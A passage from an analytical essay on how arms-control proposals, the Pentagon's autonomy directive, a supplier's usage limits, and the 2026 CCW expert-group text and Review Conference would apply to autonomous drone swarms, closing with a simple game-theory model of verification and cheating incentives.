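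The third exemption is harder to defend. Suppose a swarm over enemy territory includes a few armed drones that protect the others, and a truck-mounted gun fires on the swarm. The gun is an object, so the exemption might cover a supervised drone that selected it automatically, even though soldiers are operating the gun. The exemption makes most sense against incoming missiles and drones, but its wording isn't limited to them.

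The directive requires a new review of a modified weapon, including one changed by a software update, if its algorithms, missions, target sets or surroundings differ substantially from those the officials approved. The Pentagon itself decides what counts as substantial. The deputy secretary of defense can waive the senior review, but not the legal review, if there is an urgent military need.

In June 2026 a presidential memorandum ordered an update of the directive within 90 days. That period had ended by late September, and the 2023 edition still appears to be the latest published. An update could tighten or widen the exemptions, and the president can order either change without a vote in Congress.

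### A limit set by a supplier

A company can also restrict what armed forces do with its software. In early 2026 the AI company Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use its Claude models for fully autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans. It argued that current models were not reliable enough to select targets without a person, and that using them this way would endanger soldiers and civilians. It did not object to autonomous weapons in principle.

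The Pentagon wanted to use Anthropic's models for any lawful purpose. It said that it had no plans to use them in the ways Anthropic feared, but that a contractor should not decide how the military operates. When the talks failed, Defense Secretary Hegseth moved to label Anthropic a supply-chain risk, which threatened its business with other defence contractors. Anthropic then went to court.

The Pentagon's argument about authority has some merit, because voters can remove a government but not a supplier. However, "any lawful purpose" is a weak limit when no law requires a person to select each target. A company that thinks its product is unreliable for some use also has an ordinary reason not to sell it for that use, as a maker of car tyres might refuse to supply them for aircraft.

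A supplier's refusal does little to make swarms safer. The software a small drone uses to recognize vehicles is usually far smaller than a language model, and many firms can make it. An army is more likely to use a language model at a command post, to help plan the mission or assign tasks. Even there, the refusal protects people only until the army finds another supplier.

### British and Chinese policy

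Britain has officially held since 2022 that weapons which identify, select and attack targets without "context-appropriate human involvement" are unacceptable. Its diplomats explained what this involvement might mean at the last session of the CCW expert group (31 August to 4 September 2026). The British delegate called human mechanisms of control "only one facet" of the controls a weapon may need, and warned against focusing on responsibility at a single point in a weapon's life, according to an automatic transcript of one meeting (United Nations, *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies*, 2026).

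This is close to Ekelhof's view that control is exercised throughout the targeting process. For a swarm, Britain could accept a well-tested target profile and a small permitted area instead of requiring an operator to approve each attack. That is sensible for air defence but gives less protection in a town, where an engineer making decisions months earlier can't account for a bus that has just arrived.

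China has supported a ban in principle while defining the banned weapons very narrowly. Its 2022 working paper for the CCW describes "unacceptable" autonomous weapons by five features: they are lethal, no human intervenes at any stage, nobody can stop them after launch, they kill indiscriminately, and they learn and extend their own functions beyond what people expect. A weapon apparently needs all five to be banned, so a swarm with a working abort command would be allowed even if it selected every target itself. A swarm whose software stopped learning before launch would also be allowed.

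At a preparatory meeting in September 2026, recorded in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, China said it supported the continuous development of rules for new technologies and asked for a mandate that all parties could accept. Given the 2022 definition, China could support a treaty without giving up any weapon it is likely to want.

### What the expert group agreed

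The CCW's Group of Governmental Experts met formally for 30 days between 2024 and 2026 to draft "elements of an instrument", without deciding whether the instrument would be legally binding. It adopted the elements by consensus. The official date of adoption is 4 September, but the chair, Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, had suggested stopping the clock, and the meeting ended in the early hours of 5 September.

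The GGE on LAWS first had to define what it was discussing. Its December 2025 draft, *Rolling text* (2025), describes a combination of weapons and other technology that "can identify, select, and engage a target" without intervention. According to the United Nations transcript of the last day, the chair put on record two understandings about the newer wording.

The words "is capable of" mean that a system belongs in the category because of what it can do, whatever its main function or its designers' purpose. A swarm that normally waits for approval but has a mode for selecting its own targets would count. The group considered proposals based on purpose but did not adopt them. The definition is broader than the American directive's, under which a semi-autonomous weapon is one "intended" to engage only selected targets, although the directive's review exemption does not cover weapons with an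 autonomous mode.

The chair's other understanding defines "a specific group of targets" as a grouping that the people planning or carrying out the attack have determined themselves, such as a particular formation. If they supply only a category and the system decides which objects in it to attack, the system is still a lethal autonomous weapon. By this definition, an officer who approves a column of 50 vehicles has chosen a specific group, but approving "up to 50 vehicles of this type" supplies only a category.

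The understanding leaves a gap for groups that software assembles. An officer who approves a list of 50 scattered vehicles after looking at it for 20 seconds has formally determined the group, even though the software did nearly all the work of choosing the vehicles. The text, as the chair explained it, does not require a minimum amount of time or information for that decision.

### Control and human judgment

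The text's central requirement is for "control and human judgment", where earlier drafts had asked for "context-appropriate human judgement and control". Israel had objected that the older phrase, read as a single concept, suggested that people must keep controlling the weapon while it operates. It wanted to allow people to exercise judgment through the weapon's design, mission planning and the decision to activate the weapon. Greece preferred the old order but accepted the new one because the text made clear that people exercise the control.

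Italy summarized the result at the September preparatory meeting as allowing people to exercise this control directly or indirectly. Bangladesh had warned during the drafting that "indirectly" could reduce human involvement to something remote or procedural. That is a real risk with a swarm, because a commander who marks an area on a map in the morning has indirect control over an attack there that afternoon without having chosen the specific target.

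Ireland proposed a stronger version in which people would "retain the capacity to give effect to that judgment" throughout the weapon's operation. Singapore objected that this implied constant human control, which would be impossible in air defence because threats arrive within seconds. The time-budget arithmetic supports this objection when detection comes late, but not for a swarm that circles over a valley for half an hour. The group could have written a separate rule for defence against uncrewed weapons.

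The ICRC took a position between these two. It told the group that the law doesn't necessarily require direct human control over the weapon, but does require people to control its effects in a specific attack, which they could do by limiting the targets, area and duration. The ICRC also wanted the draft to restore its mention of the number of engagements and to restrict autonomous weapons to attacking objects that are military by nature. It insisted that the listed measures were a minimum. Canada replied that the measures were not cumulative obligations and that states should choose among them according to the circumstances.

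The outcome of that disagreement would determine how much the text restrains a swarm. If every measure is compulsory, a commander must set a time limit, an area and a suitable target profile, though the text gives no figures for any of them. If the measures are options, a commander could set a suitable target profile but no time limit and still claim to have exercised control.

### What the late changes removed

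Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots Ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) reports that Russia, the United States and some other governments pressed for changes that weakened provisions with wide support. The final version:

- no longer mentions the design and development of the weapons
- refers only to international humanitarian law, where drafts had referred to international law as a whole
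- leaves out ethical considerations
- leaves out predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability.

The chair's own summary refers to "international law applicable in armed conflict", which may be slightly wider than Human Rights Watch suggests. Both versions are narrower than the UN General Assembly's resolution of December 2025, *Lethal autonomous weapons systems*, which affirms that human rights law also applies to these weapons.

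Two of the deletions matter especially for swarms. Designers settle much of a swarm's behaviour, including how drones bid for tasks and what the software recognizes, before any commander sees it. Rules that apply only to use leave those choices to national policy. A group of interacting drones is also harder to make predictable than a single weapon. In a working paper before the session, the ICRC (2026) had linked the four deleted terms to a prohibition on using weapons whose effects people can't anticipate and limit. It saw the two provisions together as a way to implement the ban on indiscriminate attacks.

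The chair reported that the text requires that people can understand the use and anticipated effects of these weapons in different circumstances. An army that had tested 30 drones and wanted to release 300 would have trouble meeting that requirement honestly. But a requirement that the weapons be reliable would give engineers more to test.

The adopted text also omits a provision, in the draft discussed in Human Rights Watch's *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), that would have let only a human change a system's target and mission parameters. On the last day, Türkiye stated for the record that the draft paragraph did not rule out autonomous functions, such as navigation or self-protection, within parameters a person had already authorized. A few days after the text's adoption, France listed limits on a system's changes to its own mission parameters among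 the missing elements.

The draft rule, as Türkiye read it, would have set the right limits. It would have let a swarm reassign search areas after losing a drone, because that happens within the mission a person approved, but not extend its area or add a new type of target. Without the rule, the agreed elements don't clearly forbid a swarm from relaxing its own limits, though a commander who allowed this would still be accountable for the attack under existing law.

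The chair said on 3 September that he had removed one paragraph himself, according to the United Nations transcript, so not every deletion can fairly be attributed to Russia and the United States. Some delegations rejected "shall" because it sounded like a treaty, and he thought "should" might weaken existing obligations. Austria regretted the loss of the paragraph, which had covered manufacturing among other issues. The American delegate called the remaining differences technical, and wanted the text to state existing law accurately and clearly mark whatever was not law.

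That concern is legitimate, because a text that misstates the law could confuse the officers who have to apply it. But since the text was non-binding, the group could have kept reliability as advice instead of dropping it altogether.

Türkiye said that the text created no new legal obligations and should not become the basis for a binding treaty. It also said that the phrase "control and human judgment" set no standard beyond existing humanitarian law. Other delegations joined the same consensus because they saw the text as the foundation of a treaty.

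### The Review Conference of November 2026

Before the CCW's Review Conference, which takes place every five years, Amnesty International, Human Rights Watch and Stop Killer Robots asked for a one-year mandate to negotiate a new protocol, according to Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026). Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama formally proposed negotiations.

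Support for binding rules was growing, and by early September 76 states had backed negotiations on them, including 70 of the CCW's 128 parties. In October the First Committee of the UN General Assembly approved a resolution calling for negotiations on an instrument. Hürriyet Daily News' *UN chief urges ‘action’ to rein in ‘merciless’ autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that 163 states voted in favour and that the United States, Russia, Belarus, Israel and North Korea voted against.

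The CCW works by consensus, so one state can block a decision that all the others support. The conference met in Geneva from 16 to 21 November. Countries agreed to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028 but did not commit to binding rules, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (2026). The experts will also recommend what legal form the instrument should take, and Anews reports that a binding protocol remains possible.

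Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact* reports that some delegations refused to accept the word "negotiate" in the mandate. The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called the result a "significant achievement", while Stop Killer Robots called the mandate "watered-down". Both descriptions are fair, because the experts now have to produce an instrument, which is more than their previous mandate required, but any party can still prevent it from becoming law.

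Reports agree that Russia and the United States opposed a commitment to binding rules, but differ on other countries' positions. Khaama Press, relaying Reuters, also names Israel as an opponent. *Roboții ucigași sunt deja aici*, Antena 3's Romanian summary of The Guardian's reporting, lists Britain, France, Germany, Japan, South Korea and Türkiye as preferring a non-binding accord. It also says that European and NATO states, as well as China, supported a new protocol or were open to one. France had told the September meeting that it could accept a mandate to negotiate, so its inclusion among the states preferring a non-binding accord is doubtful.

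Diplomats quoted in the Romanian report accused Russia of deliberately obstructing the talks from the first day, but said the United States had looked for wording that everyone could accept. Russia says that existing law is enough, that autonomous weapons may reduce harm to civilians, and that each state should choose its own methods of human control.

States that want a treaty could negotiate one outside the CCW, as they did for the 2008 ban on cluster munitions. Such a treaty could be stricter because opponents could not veto it. But it would not bind them, and they include some of the states investing most in these weapons. South Africa, which wants negotiations, warned in September that moving them outside the CCW could deepen the divisions.

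### What the main proposals would do to a swarm

The ICRC wants a binding treaty that bans unpredictable autonomous weapons and those that target people directly. The treaty would also limit all other autonomous weapons, including by restricting their targets to military objectives by nature, as the ICRC (2026) recommended to the expert group. The United States prefers to clarify how existing law applies. At the September meeting, its delegate proposed expert subgroups on legal and technical issues and voluntary exchanges in which states would describe how they carry out their obligations.

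Zachary Kallenborn, an American researcher who studies drone warfare, argued in a 2021 essay for the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists that governments should treat armed, fully autonomous swarms as weapons of mass destruction. In his view, such swarms can cause mass harm, and no human controls them to keep that harm away from civilians.

In a 2021 report for the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre proposed an agreement on incidents between autonomous systems. They modeled it on the 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement, in which the United States and the Soviet Union promised, among other things, to keep their ships clear of each other and not to aim guns at the other side's ships in mock attacks.

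The table shows how the four proposals would apply to two swarms that select their own targets. One hunts rocket launchers in a valley and the other hunts soldiers.

| Proposal | Swarm that hunts launchers | Swarm that hunts soldiers |
|---|---|---|
| ICRC | Allowed if its effects are predictable, within limits on area, time and number of attacks | Banned |
| Kallenborn | Treated as a weapon of mass destruction if it is large enough | The same |
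| United States | Allowed if its use complies with existing law | The same |
| Horowitz and Scharre | Allowed, with rules for encounters with a rival's forces | The same |

Only the ICRC's proposal distinguishes between the two swarms. It would not affect a swarm like Pasika, whose operator identifies the targets, even if those targets were soldiers. The Swedish drone that chose an armoured engineering vehicle by itself could also remain legal, because such a vehicle is military by nature. However, the drone's user would have to limit where and for how long it searched.

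### Definitions that software can change

Kallenborn's category depends on a swarm's size, so he has to set a minimum. A swarm of 10,000 drones that hunted people through a city would deserve to be called a weapon of mass destruction. The term would be a big stretch for most swarms recorded in combat, which have had only a handful of drones, each with a small explosive.

If a treaty set the line at 100 drones, an army could fly four swarms of 25 and link them later with a software update. The treaty could instead count all the drones under one command, but that would include piloted drones that never act as a swarm, and an army might own thousands of those. The category also depends on autonomy. Unlike nerve gas, a swarm of 10,000 drones could leave the category through a software change that required a person to approve each attack, and re-enter it when someone removed that requirement.

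The ICRC's proposed ban on unpredictable weapons has a similar weakness, since predictability is a matter of degree and depends on the surroundings. A swarm that is predictable over open sea may not be in a market town. A test based on a specific attack, which the ICRC also uses, deals with this better than a list of banned models would. The ICRC's proposed ban on targeting people is clearer. The Ukrainian kit that sorts objects into classes includes a class for infantry, which an autonomous weapon could not use to trigger an attack under the ban.

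The expert group's capability test closes the loophole for weapons whose autonomous mode is switched off, but it may cover too few weapons or too many. If "capable" refers only to the installed software, an army can keep its drones outside the category until it installs an update. If it also refers to what a drone could do after an update, almost any armed drone with a camera and a decent processor qualifies.

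Horowitz and Scharre largely avoid this problem by not regulating how targets are selected in war. A rule that uncrewed aircraft must stay 500 metres from a rival's ships applies whether software or a pilot is flying them, so nobody has to decide which aircraft are autonomous. Their proposal would make an accidental clash in a narrow strait less likely, but it would not protect civilians from being mistaken for targets.

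### Verification and the incentive to cheat

The earlier model of two rival states shows how good verification would have to be. Each state gets 3 if both keep human approval and 2 if both automate. Suppose that a state which breaks the agreement in secret gets 3 + g, where g is its extra gain, and that exposure leads the rival to automate too, so that both get 2. If q is the probability of exposure before the cheating pays off, cheating is worth:

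(1 − q)(3 + g) + 2q

Breaking the agreement has an expected payoff below 3, the reward for keeping it, when the probability of exposure, q, is greater than g ÷ (1 + g), where g is the gain from breaking it. The probability has to be above 50% with the model's original gain of 1, above 20% with a gain of 0.25, and above 75% with a gain of 3. These numbers are invented, but they show that a rule can survive weak verification if breaking it brings little advantage.

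Inspectors would be unlikely to detect violations of most limits on target selection, because the relevant settings are hidden in software that a state could change after an inspection. Chemical weapons inspectors can look for particular substances and equipment, but factories that make armed drones use many of the same parts as those that make civilian drones.

Evidence from the battlefield would help a little in determining whether a swarm chose its own targets. A captured drone might contain a target profile for people, or a log of an attack it made after losing its link to the operator. But the explosion usually destroys a drone's memory, and the deaths of soldiers in a field wouldn't reveal whether the swarm selected them itself or followed an operator's order. Tamper-resistant recorders of the kind Altmann and Sauer suggest could show which happened, if the recordings were stored away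 from the drone and the state that used the swarm agreed to hand them over.

The incidents agreement is the least vulnerable to cheating. A rival's radar can measure whether a swarm kept its distance, so violations would probably be detected, and a state gains little by risking an accidental clash. Cheating is less of a concern with voluntary guidance, because a state that ignores it has broken no promise. Exchanges of information about national practice may still be useful, since they could show that a rival is more cautious than planners had assumed. But these exchanges alone would be unlikely to reassure a worried planner, because a state can describe its careful review procedure and leave out the waivers it grants.

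Not all existing bans depend on inspectors. The CCW's protocol on blinding lasers has no inspection system, and armies have largely kept to it, probably in part because g in the model was small: they had little use for lasers designed to blind people permanently when they could use ordinary weapons instead.

A ban on autonomous weapons that hunt people would be harder to keep, because armies badly want to stop infantry. But the ban would still allow swarms whose operators approve the targets, and Pasika's user called that kind of swarm highly effective against massed assaults. An army would therefore gain fairly little by breaking the ban while the link to the drones works and the operator can keep up. It would gain much more under heavy jamming, so armies would be most tempted to break the ban when nobody could watch or stop the drones.
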